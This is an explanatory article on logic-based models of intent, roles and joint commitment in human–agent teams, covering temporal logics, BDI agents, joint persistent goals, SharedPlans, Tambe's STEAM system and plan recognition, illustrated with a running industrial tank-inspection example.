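# Logic-based models of intent and roles in human–agent teams: do they make collaboration safer?

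## What is a logic-based model of intent?

A logic-based model of intent is a statement of what a person wants, written in a language with rules of meaning exact enough for a machine to check whether a behaviour matches it. Engineers write such statements for human–agent teams, in which people and artificial agents (robots or software) depend on one another's actions to reach a common goal. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies with human participants, describes these teams by their shared goals, division of responsibilities and continuing coordination. Their work ranges from writing and medical diagnosis to nuclear sites and space missions, where a misunderstood instruction can have serious consequences.

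A logic-based model of intent combines temporal logic with a philosophical account of intention. Computer scientists developed temporal logics to specify what hardware and software must do over time, and roboticists adopted them. In a model of intent, the logic is used to specify what should happen. Philosophers of action explained how intending something differs from merely wanting it, and AI researchers built agents based on their account, which describes how an agent keeps to a course of action as circumstances change.

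### An instruction as a formula

Suppose an operator at an industrial site tells two robots: "Inspect the tank, then report, and keep away from the crew." In linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about the order of events, the instruction becomes

F(inspect and F report) and G(not near_crew)

The terms inspect, report and near_crew are atomic propositions, statements that are either true or false at any given moment. Someone must define when each one is true. In this example, inspect is true while a robot's camera is recording the tank wall, report is true while a robot is sending its findings to the operator, and near_crew is true whenever either robot is within three metres of a crew member. A behaviour is then a sequence of steps, each labelled with the propositions true at that step, and every possible sequence either satisfies the formula or violates it.

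F means "eventually": F report is true at a step if report holds at that step or at some later one. G means "always": G(not near_crew) is true if near_crew is false now and at every later step. "And" and "not" have their ordinary logical meanings. One F sits inside the other because the order matters. The first half of the formula requires a step at which inspect holds and from which, looking forward, a report is still to come (or is happening at that very moment). Here are two runs:

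| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | none | none | inspect | none | report | none |
| Run 2 | none | near_crew | inspect | none | report | none |

Run 1 satisfies the formula. Run 2 contains the same inspection and report but violates the formula, because a robot came too close to someone at step 1 and an "always" condition must hold at every step.

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) derives F and G from a more basic operator, "until". The formula p U q is true at a step if q holds then or later and p holds at every step before q does. F q is shorthand for "true U q", and G p for "not F not p". "Until" can also enforce a stricter order. The running formula allows a robot to send a premature report, inspect the tank and then report again; adding (not report) U inspect rules that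 out. The formula does not show whether the human operator would mind the extra report.

### Distances and deadlines

LTL has no clock and no ruler. The first half of the formula is true of a robot that inspects the tank next year, and "near" is a yes-or-no label whose three metres sit outside the logic. Signal temporal logic (STL) puts both inside. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its operators carry time windows:

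F[0,600](tank_distance ≤ 1 and F[0,120] report) and G(crew_distance ≥ 3)

With distances in metres and times in seconds, this requires a robot to come within a metre of the tank in the first ten minutes and a report to follow within two minutes of its being there, while the smallest distance between any robot and any crew member never drops below three metres. (For simplicity, being close to the tank now stands in for inspecting it.)

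STL also gives each run a robustness score, which measures how far the run satisfies or violates a formula. For the crew clause, robustness is the lowest value of crew_distance minus 3 during the run, so a closest approach of 3.4 metres scores +0.4 and one of 2.5 metres scores −0.5. "Always" uses the worst moment in its window, "eventually" uses the best, and "and" uses the lower of its two scores. A run that gets within 0.2 metres of the tank (+0.8) and never closer than 3.4 metres to the crew (+0.4) therefore scores +0.4 on those two requirements together. A planner can search for the run with the highest score, which helps when sensors and motors are imprecise.

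The extra precision makes verification harder. Tumova and colleagues note that an algorithm can generally decide whether a system satisfies an LTL formula, whereas the corresponding problem for STL is generally undecidable. The precision also comes from whoever wrote the formula, who chose the three metres, ten minutes and two minutes when the operator had said only "keep away".

### Tracking what remains to be done

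A robot following the LTL formula needs to know where it stands. For this, software translates the formula into an automaton, a graph of states and transitions that records which parts of the formula are still open. The running example needs four states:

| State | What remains | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Inspection, then report | inspect leads to Inspected (or straight to Done if report holds in the same step) |
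| Inspected | Report | report leads to Done |
| Done | Only the distance from the crew | nothing except near_crew |
| Broken | Nothing can repair the run | nothing |

If near_crew holds at any step, the automaton moves from any of the first three states to Broken. A report in the Start state changes nothing, so the automaton stays in Start after the premature report. Run 1 above moves from Start to Inspected at step 2 and to Done at step 4, where it stays. Run 2 is in Broken from step 1 on.

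Such a translation exists for every LTL formula. In the worst case, the automaton grows exponentially with the length of the formula, but Tumova and colleagues say it is usually much smaller in practice. To find a plan, the software pairs every location on the robots' map with every state of the automaton, so that "in the corridor, tank not yet inspected" and "in the corridor, tank inspected" become different points in one large graph. It then searches the graph for a path that reaches Done and can continue forever without leaving it. If there is no such path, no plan in the model satisfies the formula, which is useful to know before sending out the robots.

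The robots can fulfil the "eventually inspect and then report" half of the formula in a finite number of steps, but they can't violate it in a finite number, because they could still inspect and report later. They can violate the "always keep away" half in a single step, but no finite number of steps is enough to fulfil it, because they could still come too close later.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

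The formula records the operator's intent but doesn't specify what happens inside a robot that is trying to fulfil it. Many designers use the belief–desire–intention (BDI) model for this. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, a 2025 survey, describes beliefs as what the agent knows about the world, desires as what it wants, and intentions as what it pursues with its actions. "Know" and "want" are borrowed from everyday talk about people, but in a BDI program they refer to data structures. In the logic that Rao and Georgeff built on the same idea, they have exact definitions in terms of possible worlds.

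On the industrial site, one robot's beliefs might include a map, its battery level and the last known positions of the crew. Its desires might include an inspected tank and a full battery. The robot can hold both desires even though they conflict. Once its software selects a plan, such as going to the tank by the south walkway and then recharging, that plan becomes an intention.

The distinction between desire and intention comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987), who treats intentions as elements of partial plans. Unlike a desire, an intention settles a question, and this changes which questions come next. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman says that prior plans raise the problem of how to carry them out and limit which solutions are considered. Once the robot has settled on the south walkway, it no longer weighs whether to inspect the tank. It has to work out how to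 open the walkway's gate, and it can discard any option that would take it back north. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) made this a design principle in *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning*, where they argued that a major role of an agent's plans is to limit how much further reasoning it has to do. An agent with finite computing time that reopened every question at every step would get little done, and its teammates would have trouble predicting it.

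Unlimited commitment would be worse. If the crew move onto the south walkway, the robot ought to drop its route, though perhaps not its goal. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) stated in formal logic when an agent may drop a goal, and later work extended the idea from single agents to the joint intentions of teams. The same concerns have returned with agents built on generative AI models. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) proposes letting these models draft plans and suggest beliefs, while the surrounding program applies explicit rules for when a draft becomes an intention (for instance, after human approval), monitors whether conditions still support it, and sets how often to reconsider it.

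The operator's intent, which is what she wants to happen, is different from a robot's intention, which is the plan it has adopted. A robot can be fully committed to a plan that the operator never wanted.

### Who does which part

The running formula does not name any robot, so any robot may inspect and any may report. To divide the work, the team needs roles. A role consists of goals for one member to achieve, duties that constrain how it behaves meanwhile, and the capabilities that these goals and duties require. A member can fill the role only if it has those capabilities.

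| Member | Goal | Duties | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A, inspector | Inspect the tank | Keep away from the crew; tell Robot B when the inspection is complete | Camera; can reach the tank |
| Robot B, reporter | Report to the operator | Keep away from the crew; wait for A's findings | Radio link to the operator |

Once the roles are assigned, the formula becomes F(inspect_A and F report_B) and G(not near_A and not near_B). Each task belongs to one robot, but the crew clause covers both, so either robot can break it for the team. B must report after A inspects, so B's success depends on an inspection that only A can observe directly.

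Engineering practice also separates duties from capabilities. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from standards, technical reports and research papers into categories. Thirteen concern who is responsible for what, such as a rule that a system indicate whether a person or the machine should perform an operation at a given time. Sixty-four concern what the system must be able to do. Wang and colleagues divide capability further, into the ability to carry out a task and the social ability to exchange information and coordinate. Robot A needs some social ability, because if it couldn't tell B that it had finished, it could do its own part perfectly and still leave the operator without a report.

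### Four things a study can measure

Claims that a formal model makes a team "safer" or "better" can refer to quite different measurements.

Rule violations are departures from the specification, the formula or formulas that the system must satisfy. On the industrial site, these are the moments when a robot is within three metres of someone. Harm to people means injury, and more broadly strain, illness or exposure to danger. Task performance covers whether the team did the job, how fast and how well. Workload is the effort the job requires of the people involved. Researchers often measure it with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which participants rate the demands they experienced.

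Satisfying the formula is different from keeping the crew safe. A robot that passes 2.8 metres from a technician on the far side of a steel bulkhead violates the formula but endangers nobody. A robot that parks four metres from the crew satisfies the crew clause, even if it blocks their only exit and would trap them in a fire, or has a five-metre arm that could hit them. Robots can also obey the rules without doing the work. If two robots never leave their charging station, they keep their distance from the crew, and because "eventually" has no deadline, an hour's log of their idleness contains no violation. Blurred pictures of the tank wall would count as an inspection under the definition above, though they may be useless to the operator. She could also get a log without violations, a good inspection and an unhurt crew by approving every turn the robots make, but finish the shift exhausted.

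Much of the research on human–agent teams does not measure harm. The representative measures that Wang and colleagues tabulate include trust, self-efficacy, communication quality, rapport and willingness to keep using the system, and they name accuracy, efficiency and quality as common measures of how well members perform their roles. They list no measure of injury. This is understandable, since most of these experiments put nobody in physical danger, but good results on those measures are weak evidence about injuries. Specialists in the field also take a wider view of safety than a distance rule can express. The five experts whom Mavridou and colleagues interviewed emphasised that safety cannot be reduced to collision avoidance or fail-safe mechanisms, and wanted it to cover workspace design, fatigue and the variability of human behaviour too.

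### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system satisfies its specification, while validation checks that the specification matches what people want. Temporal logic is a powerful tool for verification, and most of the "provable guarantees" in the robotics literature are verification results.

Even those guarantees hold only within a model. To prove that the robots will keep three metres from the crew, an engineer has to assume something about how the crew move. If the model treats people as adversaries who may do anything, probably no plan can guarantee that distance, because a person can walk up to a robot. If it assumes that the crew stay inside a marked zone, a plan may well exist, but the guarantee lasts only as long as they stay there. Tumova and colleagues describe a common method, GR(1), that writes such assumptions into the specification as an if–then statement,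 "if the assumptions hold, then the goal holds". Such a statement is true whenever its first part is false, so once a crew member steps out of the zone, the robots satisfy the specification whatever they do next.

Validation fails in a different way, and a very small error in a formula can cause it. In their tutorial, Tumova and colleagues describe a robot that must "avoid the epoxy floor", but the formula they give contains "not G epoxy" instead of "G not epoxy". The robot should never be on the epoxy, but the formula as written only requires it to be off the epoxy at least once. This is presumably a typographical error, and the tutorial's methods don't depend on it. But a planner working from that formula could return a route straight across the epoxy floor, along with a correct proof that the route satisfies the specification. Verification cannot detect the mistake because it takes the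 formula as given, so someone who knows what the floor is for has to check that the formula matches what was intended.

That comparison will not reveal what the operator herself overlooked. When she said "keep away from the crew", she may not have thought about the exit, in which case a formula that captures exactly what she meant will leave it out too.

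## How does logic describe a team's shared commitment?

Robot A tells Robot B when it has inspected the tank because an engineer wrote that duty into A's role. The engineer didn't specify what A should do if it arrives and finds that the crew have cut the tank up for scrap. Theories of teamwork try to derive such duties from the team's commitment, so that nobody has to foresee every case.

*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts a convoy with ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate by signs and rules but are not a team. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows that a convoy needs more than drivers who each intend to do their part and know that the others intend the same. Suppose one driver is leading another home. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives, he has no reason to go on leading, and nothing in the arrangement stops him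 from speeding off. Even a considerate leader may drive on when the follower pulls over with engine trouble, because he may conclude that the follower now knows the way. A follower who foresees this may be afraid to pull over.

### The joint persistent goal

The remedy relies on mutual belief. A team mutually believes something when every member believes it, every member believes that every member believes it, and so on without end.

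Levesque and colleagues reject a simple definition of joint commitment that treats the team as one large agent, whose members all keep the goal until they mutually believe that they have reached it or never will. The problem is that one member may find out alone that the goal is impossible. A rational agent drops a goal it believes impossible, so this member drops it at once, before the team has formed a mutual belief. Because the definition requires every member to keep the goal until then, it implies that the team was never jointly committed.

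They therefore weaken what each member has to hold on to. Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, a 1997 paper, sets out the resulting definition. A team has a joint persistent goal p, held for a reason q, when three conditions are met:

1. The members mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that each of them wants p to become true eventually.
3. Until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, they mutually believe that each of them holds p as a weak goal.

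On the industrial site, p is "someone has inspected the tank and reported", and q is "the operator still wants the inspection". The goal becomes irrelevant when q is false. A robot holds p as a weak goal if it is in one of these situations:

- It does not believe that p is true, and it wants p to become true.
- It believes that p is achieved, and it wants the team to believe this mutually.
- It believes that p is impossible, and it wants the team to believe this mutually.
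- It believes that p is irrelevant, and it wants the team to believe this mutually.

### Where the duty to inform comes from

Suppose Robot A finds the scrapped tank. It now believes that p is impossible, and B knows nothing about it. The duty to tell B follows in a few steps:

1. The team has no mutual belief that p is impossible, achieved or irrelevant, so A must still hold p as a weak goal.
2. A cannot want p to become true, because the theory requires an agent's goals to be consistent with its beliefs.
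3. A does not believe that p is achieved, and it has no reason to think the operator has lost interest.
4. The only situation left is the one in which A wants the team to believe mutually that p is impossible.
5. A must go on wanting this until the team does believe it, which normally means sending B a message.

The same reasoning obliges A to speak up if it learns that someone else has already completed the job. Tambe's version adds irrelevance to the original theory, which closes a gap in the 1990 definition. That definition let a team dissolve its commitment once everyone mutually believed that q was false, but its weak goal did not cover a member who discovered this alone. Read literally, it would make a robot that privately heard of the operator's cancellation continue the inspection, with no duty to tell the others.

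The proof depends on strong assumptions. Its first step goes from "the team mutually believes that A holds the weak goal" to "A holds the weak goal". This step is valid only because Levesque and colleagues assume that agents are never wrong about their own beliefs and goals. They also assume that once an agent judges a goal impossible, it never changes its mind.

A member can't quit merely because it suspects that a teammate has. Levesque and colleagues argue that this persistence is rational because each member can count on the others to tell it if it is wasting its time. They add that a team would break up if its members left at the first doubt.

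The duty covers only news about the goal. If Robot A notices a gas leak beside the crew but the leak doesn't affect the inspection, the joint persistent goal gives the robot no reason to tell anyone. The rule about keeping away from the crew also fits the definition poorly, because p has to be something that isn't true yet and the robots are already keeping their distance. The theory allows an engineer to redefine p as "the inspection and report are finished, and no robot came within three metres of the crew", but the engineer has to think of doing so. With that definition, one close approach would make p impossible, and the robot responsible would have to tell its teammates.

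### SharedPlans

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, define a group's collaborative plan in terms of its members' individual intentions and mutual beliefs, without any special joint attitude. In their theory, called SharedPlans, members must agree on a recipe (a set of actions that together achieve the goal), though the recipe may have gaps. Each member intends that the group succeed and that the others carry out their parts. Someone must eventually have a plan for each part, but nobody needs to know the whole plan.

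Grosz and Kraus's main example is a dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make dessert together. Dan intends *to* make the lasagna, so he has to find a recipe and work out the steps. Kate intends *that* he succeed. She doesn't have to plan his cooking, but she can't adopt plans that would get in his way. If the kitchen has only one lasagna pan and her spinach squares need it, she has to choose another appetizer. Her intention also gives her a reason to help if he has trouble.

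Kate only needs to believe that Dan has some workable recipe, without knowing which one. This means they can communicate less, but their plans can conflict. If she doesn't know that his lasagna needs mushrooms, she may use them all in her mushroom puffs. Grosz and Kraus accept this risk because sharing every member's full plan would take an enormous amount of communication. They let designers decide how much more the members should share.

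The two theories also differ on when a member may drop a commitment and whether it must tell the others. Under a joint persistent goal, a member may abandon the goal only when it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, and must tell the others. Grosz and Kraus find this too rigid. In a SharedPlan, a member may drop an intention for other reasons, such as a shortage of resources, and telling the others is one option among several. If Robot A's camera fails, A still intends that the team inspect the tank, so it will consider telling B if it expects the message to help. If A leaves the team for another job, it explains itself only if some other intention gives it a reason to. Grosz and Kraus remark that some people explain themselves in such situations and others don't, and that designers can build agents of either kind. A SharedPlan therefore doesn't guarantee that an operator will be told,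 and the designer would have to add that requirement for an operator who relies on it.

### Turning the theory into a program

Neither theory is a program. Tambe turned to these theories after his software pilots, which flew helicopters in a military training simulator, kept failing as teams. Programmers had written the pilots' coordination plans case by case, which worked for two or three pilots. In demonstrations in 1995 and 1996, with more pilots and harder missions, the teams failed in ways nobody had planned for. One scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of its company waited indefinitely for its report. A commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving its company at the battle position.

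Tambe's STEAM ("a Shell for TEAMwork") is a set of 283 general rules about teamwork. It bases its commitments on joint intentions and, like SharedPlans, arranges them in a hierarchy of steps for the team, its subteams and individuals.

STEAM's basic unit is the team operator, a plan that a team carries out. Like an ordinary plan, it has rules for when to start, what to do and when to stop. Before the plan starts, a leader broadcasts a request and every member confirms. STEAM has no procedure for negotiation, and members who disagree follow the leader.

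Each agent keeps its own copy of the "team state", a record of what the team mutually believes, and can end a team operator only by updating that record. An if–then rule implements the duty to inform. If an agent's private beliefs match one of the operator's stopping conditions and the team state doesn't yet contain this fact, the rule gives the agent the goal of broadcasting it. For example, a pilot that spots enemy tanks on the way home broadcasts that the flight plan is over instead of swerving off alone. It also broadcasts the tanks' position, which the others need to evade them.

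### When a role fails

STEAM also has to work out whether the failure of one member defeats the whole team. A designer specifies this with three relations between roles:

- AND: the team operator succeeds only if every role succeeds.
- OR: one successful role is enough.
- Dependency: a member can perform its role only if a particular teammate performs its own.

Consider a larger team on the industrial site. Robot A inspects the tank and Robot B reports. Robots C and D light the tank wall, and either lamp is bright enough by itself. The team operator can succeed only if

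inspect_A and report_B and (light_C or light_D)

B's role also depends on A's. Suppose that all four robots carry cameras, and that A's camera breaks on the way to the tank. STEAM's rules would handle it like this:

1. A broadcasts that it can't perform its role.
2. Each robot checks the formula. With inspect_A false, the whole formula is false whatever the others do, so the team operator is unachievable. (If C's lamp had failed instead, D's would have kept the formula true.)
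3. The robots adopt "repair" as a new team operator. Repair is now a joint commitment too, so a robot that finds a solution, or learns that there is none, must tell the rest.
4. They look for a substitute with the right capabilities. A is out because it caused the failure. B has a camera, but the team can't do without its report, and STEAM excludes a member whose present role is critical even if it could do both jobs. C and D remain.
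5. C announces that it will inspect the tank and deletes its lighting role.

The team now needs inspect_C, report_B and light_D, and has no spare member. If D's lamp fails next, nobody can take over because B and C are both in critical roles. The repair is then unachievable, and STEAM starts a team operator for complete failure, which in the attack-helicopter missions meant returning to base.

In one case, the orders for Tambe's helicopters didn't assign anyone to scout, and a subteam with the right capabilities repaired the gap by volunteering. In another, the only scout had hit the hillside and no repair was possible, so the company flew home instead of waiting.

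Substitution lets the team keep its goal but doesn't establish that the new arrangement is as safe as the old one. STEAM matches candidates to a role using domain-specific knowledge that the designer supplies. If C is wider than A and can't pass the crew at three metres, the rules will exclude it only when the designer has made safe passage a requirement of the role.

### When a message is worth sending

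A team that announced the start and end of every operator would flood its own radio channel, so STEAM weighs each message. Let τ be the probability that the teammates don't already know the fact, Cmt the cost of miscoordination if they don't, and Cc the cost of sending the message. Silence has an expected cost of τ × Cmt, so an agent sends the message only if

τ × Cmt > Cc

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Robot B hasn't noticed the scrapped tank, that miscoordination would lose the team 50 units, and that sending a message would lose it 2. Staying silent has an expected loss of 5, so A sends the message. If radio traffic became so disruptive that a message would lose the team 8 units, A would stay silent, and one time in ten B would go on waiting for an inspection that will never happen. Tambe's pilots applied the same rule. They announced enemy tanks, because a teammate who missed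 those could be in serious trouble, but in good visibility they didn't announce that they had reached a waypoint, which everyone could see and which mattered little.

An agent may also be unsure whether what it has seen ends the team's plan. STEAM then counts the nuisance of a false alarm, along with the burden of communicating, against sending the message. The agent can also send a weaker warning that the plan is under threat.

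Tambe argues that this selectivity is compatible with the theory, which requires a commitment to reach mutual belief but doesn't prescribe sending messages to do so. That is a fair reading when teammates can plainly see the fact. But a program that stays silent at τ = 0.1 will sometimes leave a teammate uninformed, which the theory does not allow.

The result also depends on who sets the numbers. The designer sets the costs, and STEAM estimates τ by assuming that teammates in the same place see the same things. All of these values are rough (low, medium or high). Because STEAM counts costs to the team, harm to a crew member outside the team affects the decision only if the designer has included it in the cost of miscoordination.

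### What STEAM's tests showed

Tambe tested STEAM in three simulated domains.

| Domain | Largest team | STEAM rules used | Team operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack helicopters | 8 | 283 | 17 |
| Transport helicopters with escorts | 16 | 283 | 14 |
| RoboCup football | 11 | 110 | 11 |

The helicopter teams took part in about ten large simulated exercises, and the human pilots who set their missions judged them favourably. STEAM also handled all nine coordination failures that Tambe lists from the earlier system, but this is modest evidence because those failures had guided its design. The transport missions were a better test because they needed no new coordination rules. STEAM worked less well in football. Failures such as a missed pass are much harder to notice than a destroyed helicopter, so the players often couldn't recognise that a teammate had failed, and the rules for monitoring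 and repairing roles were of limited use.

To test the message rule, Tambe compared "balanced" teams, which used it, with "cautious" teams, which always communicated, and "reckless" teams, which communicated only when the stakes were high. Cautious teams completed the attack mission but sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages as balanced ones. They overloaded the single workstation running each simulation when they had more than six agents in the attack domain or seven in transport. The reckless attack team got stuck on its way to the battle position. The reckless transport team completed the standard mission with one or two messages, fewer than the balanced team, but performed inappropriately when the transports arrived late at the meeting point. Balanced teams handled every variation that Tambe reports.

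All the members of these STEAM teams were software. People set the missions and judged the flying, but nobody could get hurt. The tests support claims about coordination among programs, but finding out whether people benefit requires experiments with human team members.

### Messages that may not arrive

Both the theory and the program face the coordinated attack problem. Two armies are camped on opposite sides of an enemy and will win only if they attack together. One general sends a messenger to propose attacking at dawn, but the enemy may capture the messenger, so the general won't attack until he knows the message arrived. The other general sends a confirmation, but that messenger may be captured too, so he won't attack until he knows his confirmation arrived. Whoever sent the last message can't be sure it arrived, so no finite number of messages gives the generals mutual belief.

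The robots also can't reach mutual belief by radio alone if their radio sometimes loses messages, even if A tells B that the tank is gone and B acknowledges it. Since A's duty lasts until they reach mutual belief, A could never discharge it. Levesque and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming, for simplicity, that a team can always reach the correct mutual belief. They also suggest that the reason q might include an expiry date. Robots with reliable, synchronised clocks could then all see that the date had passed without exchanging a message.

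Tambe's practical response to lost messages is to have the leader resend its request if it gets no reply within a time limit. This fixed one of the original failures, in which two companies accidentally shared radio channels, a commander's first message was lost, and its company was stuck indefinitely. He leaves the general problem to future work, and his basic calculation of a message's value assumes that messages arrive.

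Re-sending a message makes it very likely that everyone knows what it said, which is enough for many jobs. But a proof that assumes mutual belief doesn't apply when mutual belief is only very likely. A designer can limit the danger by making the most important rules independent of messages. For example, each robot can measure its own distance from the crew and stop if it gets too close, whatever its teammates have heard.

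### Bringing people in

A person can't load STEAM's 283 rules. TEAMCORE (1999) and Machinetta (2003) dealt with this by using proxies, software agents that handle coordination for the team's members. *A Framework for Engineering Human/Agent Teaming Systems* (Evertsz and Thangarajah, 2020) describes the proxies as a uniform layer that coordinates the team regardless of how its members work internally. This allows a person to be a member too. Her proxy exchanges commitments with the other proxies in the formal protocol and communicates with her in a form she can use, such as a message on her phone. Electric Elves, a system of office assistants, gave people proxies of this kind.

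Proxies may be jointly committed in the theory's sense even if the people they represent are not. Suppose a technician agrees to drain the tank before Robot A inspects it, and her proxy records a joint commitment. The record is true only if her "OK" means that she will keep the goal until the whole team knows it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, and that she will report whatever she learns about it until then. She must also be right about her own beliefs and goals. She has probably never heard of these conditions, let alone accepted them.

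People do behave somewhat like this. Levesque and colleagues interpret the "uh-huh" and "OK" of ordinary conversation as attempts to establish and maintain the mutual beliefs that joint action needs. But under their definition, no joint commitment exists if one party suspects that the other isn't committed, even if the other thinks there is one. A robot with a realistic view of people would often have that suspicion. Grosz and Kraus, more cautious about people, offer SharedPlans as a standard for building agents, not as a complete description of human collaboration.

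Evertsz and Thangarajah point out that people, unlike programs, can't share data structures and are free to act independently of the team. Their approach is to show each person diagrams of the team's goals, roles and current plan, so she can at least see what the others expect of her.

If the technician then leaves to help an injured colleague, she has done nothing wrong, but she may well tell her supervisor and forget to tell the robot. A robot that relies on the theory will take her silence to mean that she is still draining the tank. It has to observe what she is doing to find out that she has stopped.

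## How does an agent infer intent from what people do?

Plan recognition means inferring a person's or a team's goal and plan from their actions. For example, when the technician walks away from the tank, a robot has to work out from her movements whether she still means to drain it. *Team Plan Recognition* (Rieffer-Champlin, 2023) traces the field to the 1970s, when psychologists and AI researchers used AI methods to test theories of how people understand the actions of others. One family of logic-based methods matches actions against a library of ready-made plans, and the other reasons from a model of what each action requires and changes.

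### Matching actions against a library

A plan library lists the ways in which people normally pursue each goal. The industrial site's library might have three entries:

| Goal | Steps |
|---|---|
| Drain the tank | Isolate the pump, open the drain valve, read the gauge |
| Replace the pump | Isolate the pump, unbolt it, fit a new one |
| Flush the pipes | Open the drain valve, start the pump, read the gauge |

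If the technician isolates the pump, the program can rule out flushing. If she then opens the drain valve, only draining is left, and the program can predict that she will read the gauge next. Larger libraries save space by storing a grammar, in which tasks expand into smaller tasks much as sentences expand into phrases, so recognising a plan resembles parsing a sentence.

Matching usually takes less computation than planning, but it finds only the methods that somebody has written down. If the valve jams and the technician drains the tank with a portable pump, no entry fits what she is doing.

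### Reasoning from actions and their costs

In the second family, a designer describes each action by its preconditions and effects instead of listing methods. For example, opening the valve requires someone to be at the valve and the pump to be isolated, and afterwards the tank is draining. An automated planner can combine these actions into plans that nobody wrote down, including one that uses a portable pump if the model contains that action.

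In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, showed how to get probabilities from an ordinary planner. For each possible goal G, the planner computes two costs. One is the cost of the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions O in the observed order, and the other is the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. Let Δ be the first cost minus the second. The probability of seeing O if the person is pursuing G is then

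P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

This is a logistic function, and its positive slope β sets how strongly people are assumed to prefer more efficient plans. A negative Δ means that avoiding the observed actions would make reaching the goal less efficient, so seeing them is evidence for the goal. Bayes' rule combines these likelihoods with the prior probabilities of the goals.

Suppose the technician leaves the control room by the west door. The robot's program assigns equal priors to two possible goals, draining the tank and helping an injured colleague. Each move costs 1 and β is 1.

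| Goal | Cost by the west door | Cost otherwise | Δ | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain the tank | 5 | 7 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Help the colleague | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The posterior for draining is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50), or about 0.64. The west door is on a shortest route to each goal, so efficiency alone doesn't distinguish them. Draining is more likely because any other route to it would take two more moves, whereas she could have reached her colleague just as quickly by the east door. An earlier version of the method, from 2009, kept every goal that had an optimal plan containing the observed actions, so it would have kept both goals here without ranking them.

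The agent's prior matters as much as the movements it observes. The technician agreed a minute ago to drain the tank, so 0.9 may be a more sensible prior for that goal than 0.5. Leaving by the west door would then raise the probability to 0.94, while leaving by the east door would lower it only to 0.68. In either case, a robot that acts on the most likely goal would still expect the tank to be drained.

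The 2010 method also works when the agent takes detours. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent wanders across a grid towards one of six goals without taking a shortest path to any of them. The older method rules out all six. The newer one first rates three goals on one side as most likely, then updates its estimate as the agent moves, and settles on the right goal after step 11.

It nonetheless makes the demanding assumptions that actions have predictable effects and that the person and the observer both know the complete starting situation. The calculation also compares only the best plan that includes the observed action with the best plan that avoids it. If only one of a goal's four equally good plans includes the action, the formula still gives the action a 50% probability.

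Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six domains, including logistics, computer intrusion and kitchen activities. For each problem, they generated a hidden plan and revealed between 10 and 100 per cent of its actions. When they used an optimal planner and revealed at least half of the actions, the plan's goal was always among those rated most likely. With only 10 per cent revealed, it was among them in 75 to 100 per cent of problems, depending on the domain, but sometimes many goals tied. In a word-building puzzle with 20 possible words, an average of six tied as most likely. Software produced all of the plans, and in four of the six domains they were optimal. The tests therefore show that the inference works when behaviour roughly fits the model, but they don't show how well the model fits people.

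### What a team adds

With several people and robots, a recogniser also has to find out who is working with whom, and who is filling which role. Suppose it has this record:

| Step | Technician | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isolate pump | Drive to tank | Read gauge | Drive to tank |
| 2 | Open valve | Record wall | Read gauge | Light wall |

The library contains two plans, each for two members. In the draining plan, one member isolates the pump and opens the valve while the other reads the gauge. In the inspection plan, both drive to the tank, then one records the wall and the other lights it. The recogniser looks for an exact cover, a set of plans that accounts for every cell of the record exactly once. The only solution pairs the technician with Robot B for draining and Robot A with Robot C for inspection. It also identifies each member's role, although A's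 and C's roles were indistinguishable after step 1.

Rieffer-Champlin describes several versions of this idea. Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle (2010) search for exact covers, but one action missing from the record can spoil the match. Zhuo (2019) looks for an explanation that satisfies as many of the constraints as possible, which copes with missing observations but occasionally gives wrong answers. Sukthankar and Sycara (2011) mark the points in a plan where a team must split, so that the recogniser can link each subgroup back to the larger plan.

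Planners can also infer intent. Argenta and Doyle (2017) consider different assignments of team members to goals, and treat an assignment as likelier when the planner can explain the observations at a lower total plan cost. If each member pursues one of three goals, a team of four has 81 possible assignments and a team of eight has 6,561, so Argenta and Doyle save time by re-evaluating only selected assignments after each new action. Of the seven systems in Rieffer-Champlin's comparison, theirs is the only one designed to run while the team is still working. The others analyse a record afterwards, which may help in a debriefing but is too late for a robot about to enter the technician's path.

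A team member may also act on a false belief. If the technician doesn't know that a contractor has moved the drain valve, she will walk to its old position, and a recogniser built to assume she knows the new one may infer that she has abandoned the job. Shvo and colleagues (2020) can handle such cases by using planners that represent what each agent believes. They report that their system ran out of time more often as they added agents and actions.

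Similar behaviour is not always a reliable guide to teamwork. *Intention Recognition for Multiple Agents* (Zhang, Zeng and Chen, 2022) groups agents statistically instead of by logical rules. The program compares each agent's actions with typical routes to "landmarks", states that indicate progress towards a goal, and groups agents with similar landmark probabilities. This suits people heading for the same place, but teammates with complementary roles may behave differently. For example, Robot A might drive to the tank while Robot B heads for a spot with good radio reception, even though both are working on the same inspection and report.

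### When somebody else changes the task

Someone on the team may also finish a robot's job or undo what it has done. Gomez, Sridharan and Riley (2019) address this in *Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration* with a theory of the robot's own intentions, but they don't model the people around it. The robot infers from its sensor data only that something must have happened, such as someone moving the book.

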